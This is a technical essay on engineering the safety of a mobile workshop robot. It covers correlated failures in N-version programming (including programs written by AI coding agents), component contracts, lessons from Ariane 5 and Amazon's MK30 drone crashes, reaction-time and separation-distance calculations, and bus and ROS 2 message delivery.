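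A redundant pair can serve as one component in a longer chain. If the team replaced the robot's scanner with two cheap ones at 10⁻⁶ each, the pair would contribute 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the route's total would fall to 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. That total is within PL e, even though each new scanner's failure rate is about seventeen times the original's. The drives would then be the largest contributor. However, the robot would make more unnecessary stops, because dust on either scanner's window would halt it.

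### Whether independently written programs fail independently

N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Independence is a fair assumption for hardware that wears out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on an experiment led by NASA, cautions that this assumption does not carry over directly to software, where failures come from design faults.

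In the classic 1986 test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at one university and eighteen at another, write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

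Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure counts, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

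Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these cases. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams did not help.

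The objections came mainly from Algirdas Avižienis, co-author of the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used students, a casual process, a small problem and too little testing. A more disciplined study at UCLA had found 82 faults in its six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested independence, but the NASA experiment did so with 20 programs written by a similar process, and it too rejected independence.

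The reply is convincing on the statistics. The doubts about students and small programs are fair, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications. But the UCLA programmers were also students, and nobody in the dispute produced data showing that professionals make more varied mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about seventeen times. The published failure counts imply that, if the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed roughly once per million inputs, an improvement of over six hundred times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have overstated the improvement almost fortyfold.

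AI systems now write programs cheaply, which has revived the idea. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

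Voting reduced the average from 387 failures for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But the average overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound partners outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but not the mistake that programs shared.

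In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models, many of them small or no longer recent, write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs delivered about 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all of them. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem permits. This is a problem for a robot because unusual situations are the ones in which the second program has to be right.

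### Why failure rates fit software and learned components badly

Even a single program is hard to include in the sum, because software does not wear out. The detector whose message has room for only eight people fails whenever a ninth comes into view and never otherwise. Its failure rate is the rate at which nine people gather, which might be zero in an ordinary month and several an hour on an open day. This rate depends on the workshop as much as on the program, so it changes when the robot moves to another building.

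*Dependability Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, also states that a measured failure rate may not hold outside the environment where it was measured. The standards therefore regulate how engineers develop safety software instead of requiring a failure rate for it. According to the slides, there is no basis for assuming that a prescribed process achieves a particular rate, although industry's experience with such standards has been good. When a certificate gives a safety controller a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, that number normally describes the electronics, and the only evidence for the software is that it was developed carefully.

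Testing can't supply the missing number either when the failure rate is very low, because demonstrating such a rate would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, extend this conclusion to redundant software, because experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

Learned components have the same problem in a more severe form. Suppose tests show that the person detector misses a person in one picture out of a thousand. The chance of missing someone in ten consecutive pictures is far higher than the 10⁻³⁰ calculated by treating the pictures as independent. A crouching worker whom the detector misses in one picture is still crouching in the next, so the ten pictures are closer to one trial than to ten. A second detector trained on similar pictures may well miss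 the same worker, much as the 27 programmers made mistakes with the same geometry. The laser scanner complements the detector better than a second detector would, because it measures distance and doesn't need to recognise anybody.

### Components outside the safety function

Designers usually keep a component out of the safety function if it has no trustworthy failure rate, so the weakest-component rule no longer applies to it. Suppose the person detector misses someone in the robot's path once every 100 hours, about 90,000 times as often as the protective route fails. The sum for the route still does not include the detector's failure rate, because the scanner stops the robot whether or not the detector has seen anyone.

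A collision happens only when the detector misses someone after the protective route has already failed. The route fails once in 9 million hours, and the detector's next miss usually follows within a few days, so the robot hits someone about once in 9 million hours. A better detector barely changes that rate. If retraining made misses ten times rarer, the next one would still usually come before the yearly test of the route, and collisions would fall by only about a tenth. Halving the scanner's failure rate would cut collisions by about a quarter. Testing the route every morning would cut them to roughly a ninth of the current rate, if the test caught every dangerous failure.

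This holds only if the detector cannot disturb the protective route through anything they share and the scanner covers the danger. The 1.6 m pipe violates the second condition, so the detector becomes part of the safety function, where one miss in 100 hours is 100 times the rate that even PL a allows. The workshop would do better to carry the pipe upright, or to increase the stopping distance while the robot holds it, than to look for a better detector.

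## Checking that what each component assumes is what the others provide

A failure rate measures how often a component breaks, so it misses mismatches between working components. For example, a new person detector may measure distances from the camera while the planner treats them as distances from the front edge of the base. The mismatch is there from the start, however reliable both components are. To find such mismatches, engineers write down what each component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Together these statements form the component's contract. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses the contracts to work out what the components guarantee as a system.

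### Contracts for the general route

The table gives contracts for three components of the invented robot's general route. For brevity, they cover only people standing still ahead of the robot, and every distance is measured from the front edge of the base.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Pictures are sharp and as well lit as the training pictures | The list includes everyone within 5 m, with distances correct to 0.1 m |
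| Planner | The list includes everyone within 5 m, with distances correct to 0.2 m | The path keeps the robot at least 1.8 m from everyone |
| Motion controller | The path keeps the robot at least 1.8 m from everyone | The robot stays at least 1.6 m from everyone |

The last guarantee is 0.2 m weaker than the planner's because the base can stray that far from its path.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for combining such contracts. If A is a component's assumption and G its guarantee, the component must satisfy

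A ⇒ ◇G

where ⇒ means "implies" and ◇ means "eventually". For three components in a line, the rule is:

if G₁ ⇒ A₂ and G₂ ⇒ A₃, then A₁ ⇒ ◇G₃.

In both cases here, one component provides what the next assumes. A distance correct to within 0.1 m is also correct to within 0.2 m, and the planner guarantees what the motion controller assumes. If the pictures are good, the robot will therefore keep at least 1.6 m from people, just outside the 1.5 m at which the safety controller would stop it.

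Suppose the team installs the new detector, which is just as accurate but measures from the camera, 0.4 m behind the front edge. Its distances are 0.3 to 0.5 m too long for the planner, which allows for an error of 0.2 m. The first link fails, so the rule no longer supports any conclusion about the robot. The engineer discovers this on paper, but without the check, the planner would keep 2.0 m from people according to the list, to ensure a true gap of at least 1.8 m. The true gap could be only 1.5 m, or 1.3 m once the base strays from its path. The robot would keep stopping in front of people, and the workshop might well blame the scanner.

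The check works only because both contracts state where the distance is measured from. If both had specified only "the distance to the person in metres", the link would have passed the check. Much of the benefit comes from having to write such details down.

The rule also assumes that each component meets its own contract. The detector whose message has room for only eight people has a good contract but breaks it when a ninth person appears. Engineers have to look for that kind of fault by testing the component itself or proving that it meets its contract.

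Few robots have all their components in a single line, so Luckcuck and colleagues add rules for branches and junctions. If several components receive one output, the sender's guarantee must imply each receiver's assumption. If one component has several inputs, the senders' guarantees together must imply its assumption. The junction rule relies on outputs remaining valid once produced, so that all inputs are available together. This is reasonable for a map of the walls but risky for a list of people's positions, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves 0.8 m in half a second.

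### Following the method through an inspection rover

Luckcuck and colleagues tried their method on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled rover, in a nuclear waste store. The rover had to visit 12 waypoints, measure the radiation at each and return to the entrance if a reading was dangerous. They added the contracts after the software had been written.

The method has five steps. The engineer first reduces the diagram of nodes to the ones that matter, merging or omitting others. For the rover, this left four: localisation, navigation, the radiation sensor and an "agent" program that decides where to go next. Second, the engineer writes a contract for each node in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), which also records the topics that carry the node's inputs and outputs. Third, the engineer applies the rules by hand to work out what the contracts achieve together. The last two steps, which can run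 in parallel, are to check that each node meets its contract, using whatever method suits the node, and to generate monitors that check the guarantees while the robot runs.

The third step showed that if the rover has a single position estimate and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantees will eventually hold. This was an easy case because the agent assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, and the sensor node can send no other values. Luckcuck and colleagues intended the rover as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often the rules find serious mismatches in a large robot.

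They checked the four nodes in four different ways:

| Node | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reading the code | The message format allows only one position at a time |
| Navigation | 47 simulated drives to random places | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average, 8 cm at best and 43 cm at worst |
| Agent | Model checking, an exhaustive search through the program's possible states | The program met the guarantees as rewritten for the model checker |
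| Radiation sensor | Proof by hand | Readings below 120 give green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and from 250 red |

The evidence is weakest for localisation. The simulated sensors had no noise, so a test would have revealed little. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator might want trials on a physical robot.

The navigation result is less clear than they suggest. The contract requires the rover to be at its goal but sets no tolerance. They concluded that the node met its contract by comparing the average error with the 25 cm tolerance they had set in the software. But the worst drive missed by 43 cm, so the node would have failed a contract that required the rover to stop within 25 cm every time. It would have failed even if the tolerance applied separately to each of the two directions, which would allow a miss of up to about 35 cm. The standard deviation they give, 4 mm,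 must also be wrong, because the best and worst drives alone would put it at nearly 4 cm.

Checking the agent showed that one guarantee was too weak. The rover's "inspect" command does not name a waypoint, so a program could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the guarantee by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore added a stricter version, based on the agent's record of the waypoints it had inspected.

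The agent's published contract contains another error, which neither the rules nor the model checker revealed. One guarantee is meant to send the rover to the exit when radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. As written, the formula applies to every waypoint number, not just the current one. Because no waypoint follows number 12, the formula always requires the rover to go to the exit. This contradicts another guarantee, that the rover should continue to the next waypoint. The rules missed the error because they compare one node's guarantees with the next node's assumptions, not a node's guarantees with each other. The model checker missed it because it used a hand-made translation that had the intended meaning. A team that uses contracts should therefore check each one for contradictions before combining them.

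For the last step, a tool called VANDA generated the monitors from the contracts. Each monitor is an extra ROS node that reads the relevant topics and reports any broken guarantee. Over 30 runs, the monitors added almost no time to the rover's tour. Luckcuck and colleagues first had to make the agent publish some internal information that the monitors could not otherwise read. The monitors only report violations, and overriding a component at runtime requires further design.

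To judge how widely the method applies, they looked at 56 published verifications of autonomous systems and found 20 that it would suit. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules can't yet handle.

### What the rules leave open

The rules require only that a component's guarantee "eventually" holds, which is too weak for a stop. A robot that brakes an hour after someone steps in front of it satisfies A ⇒ ◇G. Luckcuck and colleagues chose "eventually" because they had no precise timing constraints, and they expect engineers to refine it later. For the protective route, engineers have to refine it to a limit in milliseconds.

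Assumptions about the surroundings are a separate difficulty because no component guarantees them. The invented robot's detector assumes that the workshop is well lit, but nothing on the robot ensures this. VANDA's monitors check only guarantees, so if a lamp fails and the detector starts missing people, a monitor can at best report that the detector broke its contract, when in fact the detector's assumption no longer held. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest monitors for such assumptions as future work. A simple one on the invented robot could measure the brightness of each picture and slow the robot when the picture is too dark. Noticing that the detector has missed somebody is much harder, since the monitor would need another way to detect that person.

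Nodes that the engineer omits in the first step go unexamined. Luckcuck and colleagues let an engineer omit software that wide use has shown to be reliable, such as move base, a popular ROS package for path planning. Wide use is some evidence of reliability, but in Navigation2, the package's successor in ROS 2, Chen and colleagues found a "cancel" request that crashed the control module while the robot kept driving. An engineer who omits a node because of its reputation should at least write down what the other nodes assume about it, including what it does when it crashes.

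The result may also fall short of what the team needs. Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to another rover, for which an earlier project had started with the requirement that the battery must never run out and proved it from the component contracts. Using their own rules, Luckcuck and colleagues showed only that the rover recharges fully when required. A rover that recharges fully every time it reaches the charger can still run flat on the way there. Working upward from contracts can reveal properties that nobody thought to require, but for a known hazard it is better to state the requirement first and check whether the contracts imply it.

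Loops are even harder to check. The invented robot's movement changes what the camera sees next, so the detector's input depends partly on the motion controller's output. Luckcuck and colleagues' basic rules exclude contracts that depend on each other in a circle. They offer an extension for loops, but it requires every node to finish and give a correct result for each input.

### Giving a learned component a contract

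The detector's contract is by far the hardest to verify of the three for the general route. No one can write a formula that decides from pixel values whether a picture contains a person, which is why engineers train a detector. The condition "as well lit as the training pictures" is also vague, and good lighting doesn't help if the person is crouching and nobody in the training pictures was.

*Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain of three components. A detector reports obstacles, a planner produces paths that avoid them, and an agent chooses the shortest path. The researchers formally verified the planner and the agent but only tested the detector, because it might contain a learned component. Their rule for combining the components' guarantees then implies that valid camera input eventually leads to the shortest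 obstacle-free path. The logic is sound, but every later step relies on the detector's guarantee, which has the weakest evidence.

One response is to put a probability in the contract. *Stochastic contracts for cyber-physical system design under probabilistic requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) developed such contracts for control systems. In the simplest version, each component may break its guarantee with some small probability. If each guarantee, when kept, meets the assumptions of the components that rely on it, the probability that the last guarantee fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, whether or not the components fail independently.

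Suppose the invented robot meets 20 people an hour and the detector misses one of them every 100 hours, which is one encounter in 2,000. If the planner and the motion controller each break their guarantees at most once in 100,000 encounters, the total is

0.0005 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00052,

or about one encounter in 1,900. Almost all of that comes from the detector, so proving the planner perfect would hardly change it. The figure also applies only to encounters like the ones in the tests. If the robot moves to a workshop where people often kneel to reach low shelves, the detector's probability changes and the contract needs new evidence.

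Another response is to work out what the robot as a whole needs from the detector, which may be less than a correct answer for every picture. At 1.0 m/s, the robot takes two seconds to go from 5 m to 3 m away from a standing person, and the detector processes 25 pictures in that time. If the planner keeps a record of everyone detected, the detector needs to find the person in only one of those pictures. This guarantee is much easier to meet, and the team can test it by driving the robot at people-shaped dummies instead of scoring single pictures. It still fails for the crouching worker whom the detector misses in all 25 pictures.

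In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues developed two ways to analyze an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways using a camera and a neural network. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, they measured how often the network confused one position with another on representative images. They then replaced the camera and network with a model that makes the same errors at the same rates, and calculated how the complete system would behave. In related work, they left the network out and computed the weakest assumption about its outputs under which the aircraft would stay safe. A monitor can check that assumption during operation.

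These methods replace the question of whether the network is correct, which is impossible to answer, with questions that engineers can answer. But the answers depend on how representative the images are, and nobody can prove that a set of images includes every posture and lighting condition. For the invented robot, the methods are a good way to decide how much the detector contributes and how to test it, but they don't justify removing the scanner.

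### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A contract can include only the assumptions that someone has noticed. Rushby points out that teams who don't know about each other develop components for general use, so it takes luck or unusual foresight for one team's guarantees to match another's assumptions. He recommends calculating the least that a component needs from its surroundings to work, and shows how software can help to find this early in a design.

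His example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A splitter sends the same input to two identical processors, which perform the same calculation, and a checker compares the results. If the results agree, the checker passes one on. If they differ, it raises a fault flag and the pair shuts down. The obvious weakness is that both processors could fail and produce the same wrong result.

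Rushby used a program that searches automatically for sequences of events that break a stated property. The property was that the output is correct whenever the fault flag is down. He began with no assumptions, and each time the program found a counterexample, he added an assumption that excluded it. To keep the example simple, he took the checker to be perfect. When the search found no more counterexamples, he had four assumptions:

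- If both processors are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If two sound processors receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If the processors receive different inputs and at least one of them is faulty, their outputs differ.
- If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one.

The second assumption is easy to overlook because people naturally expect different inputs to give different outputs. Suppose the invented robot's safety controller is a self-checking pair and someone is 1.2 m away. A faulty splitter delivers 1.8 m to one processor and 2.4 m to the other. Both correctly calculate from their inputs that nobody is within 1.5 m, so both output "no stop" and the checker detects no disagreement. A safety controller is especially vulnerable to this because it has only two possible outputs, so many different inputs produce the same one.

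A splitter can be as simple as a solder joint between wires, but Rushby notes that a poor joint can weaken the signal until one processor reads a 1 and the other a 0. He explains that a routine analysis would probably miss the problem because engineers often simplify a design by replacing the real calculation with something like x + 1, which never gives the same result for two different inputs. Rushby's method leaves the calculation unspecified, so the search can consider calculations that give the same result for different inputs.

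The fix is for each processor to send the checker its input as well as its output. The checker then receives 1.8 m and 2.4 m and raises the fault flag, and the robot stops. The pair no longer needs the second assumption.

Rushby regards the first and third assumptions as acceptable because they fail only if two faults occur at once. That is reasonable if the faults are independent, but a voltage dip could affect both processors together. The last assumption is still unresolved. If the splitter wrongly sends 1.8 m to both processors, comparing their inputs won't reveal the error, and the team needs protection that begins at the scanner, such as a check code attached to each reading.

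### Ariane 5 and the MK30 delivery drone

A self-checking pair also offers no protection against a wrong assumption in the software that both halves run. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, had two identical units for measuring its position and movement. Their software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed in both units within a tenth of a second of each other, and both shut down. The flight computer then read diagnostic data from a failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

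The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the number could not grow too large. That was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5, which followed a different flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nothing prompted anyone to check the assumption against it. The reused units still worked as they always had, but their assumption no longer matched the rocket. The flight computer was also designed on a false assumption, that everything the units sent was flight data. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

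In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) entry for one of the crashes, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power in flight. Nobody was hurt. According to an NTSB statement quoted by DroneDJ (2025), the drones wrongly detected a touchdown.

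The roles of lidar and rain are less certain. Bloomberg, drawing on NTSB documents, reported that the wrong readings came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reprinted that account. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The short entry that RecallCheck reproduces mentions neither lidar nor rain.

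The entry doesn't mention backup sensors either. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacks a backup landing sensor that its predecessor had. The sensor was a pair of metal prongs, called squat switches, that were pressed in when the drone stood on the ground. According to Futurism's *Droning On*, one source said that the older drone's software confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. If so, a wrong altitude reading alone could not have confirmed a landing. Amazon called the report misleading and told Bloomberg that it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 is safer than earlier models. It also objected to the claim that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes, and no published test has shown whether they would have.

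Even the undisputed facts show a broken contract. The software that cuts the engines assumes that a reported landing is real, and after the update the altitude reading no longer supported that assumption. If the sources are right about the switches, Amazon had also removed a component that used to protect against errors in the altitude reading. A team reviewing each change separately could find both acceptable and miss that each makes the other riskier. The environment can break the same assumption without any update. FLYING reports that Amazon paused its commercial drone service in January 2025 because dust was interfering with the altitude sensors, a problem it had discovered in the Arizona desert.

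### What to recheck after an update

Contracts make it possible to work out which checks an update affects. Suppose a component had assumption A and guarantee G, and its new version has A′ and G′. Every link that held before will still hold if

A ⇒ A′ and G′ ⇒ G.

If the new version needs no more than the old one and provides at least as much, the team only has to check that it meets its own contract. Luckcuck and colleagues demonstrated this by writing a second version of the rover's agent in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that programs meet their contracts. The contracts of the other three nodes did not change. The Dafny version was a model, so someone would still have to turn it into a ROS node without introducing mistakes.

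If the new version of a component assumes more, the team rechecks the links from the components that supply it. If it guarantees less, the team rechecks the links to the components that receive its output. Suppose retraining increases the detector's distance error from 0.1 to 0.15 m. The planner allows 0.2 m, so the link holds and no further checks are needed. If the error grows to 0.3 m, the link fails. The team can repair it by having the planner keep 2.1 m instead of 2.0 m from each person's listed position. The planner then still guarantees 1.8 m, so the motion controller needs no new check.

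Ariane 5 shows that this is not enough, because its software stayed the same while the vehicle around it changed. The team has to start from whatever has changed, including surroundings, loads and settings, and find every assumption that depends on it. Removing a component also removes its guarantee. The table applies this method to the invented robot.

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The motion controller may stray 0.35 m from the path instead of 0.2 m | The result for the whole route, since the guaranteed gap falls from 1.6 m to 1.45 m and the scanner will stop the robot more often |
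| Top speed rises from 1.0 to 1.4 m/s | Every assumption about speed or braking, including the scanner's 1.5 m, since the braking distance rises from 0.25 m to 0.49 m |
| The workshop installs new lamps | The detector's assumption about its pictures |
| A cheaper scanner replaces the old one | The protective route, and the decision to leave the detector out of the safety function |
| The app shows sharper video | Every component that shares the camera, the main computer or the network with the app, although no contract in the table of three has changed |

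Checking the last row requires the map of shared resources as well as the contracts, because the three contracts describe only messages and positions, and more video can slow the planner without changing either.

Retraining the detector can change its response to any picture, including pictures that the old version handled well. With ordinary code, engineers can often see which behaviour a one-line correction affects. After retraining, the team should therefore repeat all of the detector's tests, not only those for the weakness it set out to correct, and compare the two versions picture by picture. The average result may improve even if the detector has started to miss a new group of people.

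## Bounding delay, loss and corruption in communication

The contracts for the general route assume that messages arrive, but the list of people may reach the planner late, damaged or not at all. On the invented robot, the stop order shares a cable with the tablet's video. An engineer therefore has to limit the delay and decide what the robot does when a message exceeds it.

### What can happen to a message

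A link can spoil a message in six ways:

| Fault | Example on the invented robot |
|---|---|
| Loss | A loose connector interrupts the cable and a stop order never arrives |
| Delay | Scanner readings wait behind video |
| Repetition | A network switch sends an old "nobody near" reading a second time |
| Reordering | An old list of people arrives after a newer one |
| Corruption | Electrical noise from the motors turns 1.2 m into 9.2 m |
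| Misattribution | The safety controller mistakes a technician's test message for a scanner reading |

A faulty sender can do more damage than a faulty link. Rushby describes how a component on a shared network may transmit over other components' messages, or transmit constantly so that the others cannot communicate at all. Engineers call a component that transmits constantly a babbling idiot. If the server program for the operator's app crashes, the robot loses its video, but if the program sends the same picture without pause, the stop order may not reach the robot, so the robot's least important component can limit its safety.

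### Adding up the reaction time

The reaction time is the longest time from an event in the world to the robot's response. Suppose a component starts a run every P milliseconds and delivers its result within R milliseconds of the scheduled start. In the worst case, something changes just after the component has read its input. The change then waits up to P for the next run and up to R for the result. The next component may also have just read its input, so its waiting time adds in full:

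T = (P₁ + R₁) + (P₂ + R₂) + … + (Pₙ + Rₙ)

*Estimating Latencies of Task Sequences in Multi-Core Automotive ECUs* (2018) applies the same reasoning to car electronics. A safe limit on delay has to include the longest gap between two runs of the first task and hold for every possible offset between the tasks.

Suppose the team has upgraded the general route. The camera now takes a picture every 33 ms and the planner computes a path every 50 ms. The detector still takes 80 ms to process each picture, but starts one only every 100 ms to leave the main computer some spare time.

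| Component | Period (ms) | Response (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 33 | 10 |
| Person detector | 100 | 80 |
| Planner | 50 | 30 |
| Motion controller | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 193 | 124 |

The reaction time is 317 ms, although the response times add up to only 124 ms. Before the robot begins to brake, someone walking at 1.6 m/s therefore covers 507 mm, rather than the 198 mm calculated from the response times alone. Losing one message from the detector adds another 100 ms and 160 mm, because the planner has to wait for the next message. With the original settings (a picture every 50 ms, a new detection every 80 ms and a path every 100 ms), the same response times give a reaction time of 364 ms.

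Testing can easily miss the worst case. If every wait lasts half a period on average, a typical measurement is about 220 ms. The three programs on the main computer share a clock, but the offsets between them depend on when each one started, so a restart may delay the robot's reaction by tens of milliseconds. Running every program at its slowest doesn't guarantee the worst case either, because if one component finishes early, the next may pick up a different result and the whole chain can react later. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) removes this effect by fixing in advance which run reads which result, but it deliberately delays some tasks. The sum above allows for every alignment, so it also covers this effect, provided the periods and response times are right. Response times grow when programs compete for a processor.

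The sum also limits how old a picture can be when the robot acts on it. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, once a system has warmed up, its longest reaction time equals the greatest age of the data behind its actions.

### From reaction time to separation distance

ISO 13855 translates time into distance for machine safeguards. ISO (2024) published the third edition in November 2024 and withdrew the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as

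S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, which must be at least 100 mm. K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm, and T is the response time of the whole system, including the machine's stopping time. D_DS allows for a person reaching over, through or under the protective field, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Z covers further supplements, probably including a scanner's measuring error.

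On the protective route, a person may step in just after the laser beam has passed. The beam takes up to 40 ms to come round again, and the scanner may need another 40 ms to complete the sweep and send it. The safety controller checks every 20 ms, so the result may wait up to 20 ms for the next check, which we assume takes up to another 20 ms. The drives then need 20 ms to start braking. These delays add up to 140 ms. With half a second of braking, T is 0.64 s, so K × T is 1,024 mm.

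The formula in this form assumes a stationary machine. This robot travels 140 mm before it brakes and 250 mm while braking. Adding both to the distance from the formula gives 1,414 mm, which is within the 1.5 m at which the safety controller orders a stop. Builders of mobile robots should consult the new edition of BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), which lists a "dynamic separation distance" for mobile applications among its additions.

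The remaining 86 mm has to cover D_DS, Z and the distance closed while messages are on the network. An outstretched hand alone takes up more than that, so the workshop should enlarge the 1.5 m zone or slow the robot down. At 0.8 m/s, 364 mm would remain. At the present settings, the gap closes by 2.6 mm every millisecond. If the team keeps those settings and ignores outstretched hands, the scanner reading and the stop order can together spend at most 33 ms on the network before the robot touches someone.

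### Event-triggered and time-triggered buses

A bus is a communication line that several components share. On an event-triggered bus, a component transmits when it has something to send, and many such buses let the message with the highest priority go first. If the stop order has top priority, it waits only for the packet already being sent. A full packet of 1,500 bytes takes 0.12 ms at 100 Mbit/s, so the video would hardly delay it. But the delay stays this short only if every sender uses the right priority and pauses between messages. A faulty component that keeps sending at top priority can block the bus.

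On a time-triggered bus, components transmit according to a timetable. Suppose the invented robot's network repeats a 10 ms cycle of ten 1 ms slots, with one for the scanner, one for the safety controller, six for video and two for the rest. A stop order that just misses its slot waits up to 10 ms for the next one and takes 1 ms to transmit. The scanner reading can also take 11 ms, so the two messages need at most 22 ms, which fits within the 33 ms however much video the operator requests.

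With the timetable, the stop order can take about 90 times as long in ordinary operation as it would with top priority on an event-triggered bus. Slots stay empty when the components assigned to them have nothing to send, so the video never gets more than 60% of the capacity. Adding a component may require a new timetable, and all the clocks have to be synchronized. Synchronized clocks also let the team schedule the safety controller's check just after the scanner's slot, which avoids most of the 20 ms wait between them.

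A timetable alone can't keep a faulty component from transmitting in another component's slot. Designers therefore add a bus guardian, a separate device that connects a component to the bus only during its own slot. Fault-injection experiments on a prototype of the Time-Triggered Architecture, an early design of this kind, persuaded its developers that they needed independent guardians. Rushby's *Bus Architectures For Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* reviews that architecture alongside three others for aircraft and cars (SAFEbus, SPIDER and FlexRay). On an event-triggered bus, a guardian can instead limit how often a component transmits.

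Rushby considers such extra components the only way to separate senders that may be faulty or malicious, but he warns that they can fail too, so the designs are demanding. A guardian that blocks a healthy safety controller stops the robot, provided the drives brake when they receive no messages. A guardian stuck open does no harm by itself, so the fault may go unnoticed until the component it guards starts to babble. The team therefore has to test the guardians regularly and give each one a clock and power supply separate from those of the component it guards.

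A single workshop robot probably needs only a network switch that limits the tablet's traffic or a separate cable for the protective route. A full time-triggered bus makes more sense when many critical components have to share one network.

### How ROS 2 delivers messages

A ROS 2 program passes its messages to middleware, software that finds the subscribers and delivers the messages over the network. The default middleware follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard, which originated in aerospace and defence. Since 2025, ROS 2 has given the same level of support to Zenoh, a newer alternative.

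Developers can choose delivery settings for each topic, but the settings' names can suggest guarantees that DDS doesn't provide. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* that among settings such as reliability, deadline and priority, only reliability enforces any delivery behaviour in DDS. The deadline setting signals that a message is late but doesn't speed it up. Priority is only a hint, which each version of DDS may handle differently. They note that Zenoh does deliver by priority, though one of them works on Zenoh. A team that sets a 30 ms deadline for the stop order will therefore be alerted when the order is late, but still has to write the code that brakes the robot in response.

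The reliability setting has two options. With "best effort", the sender transmits each message once. With "reliable", it keeps a copy and periodically sends a heartbeat, a short note of which messages it has sent. The receiver answers with a list of the ones it is missing, and the sender transmits those again.

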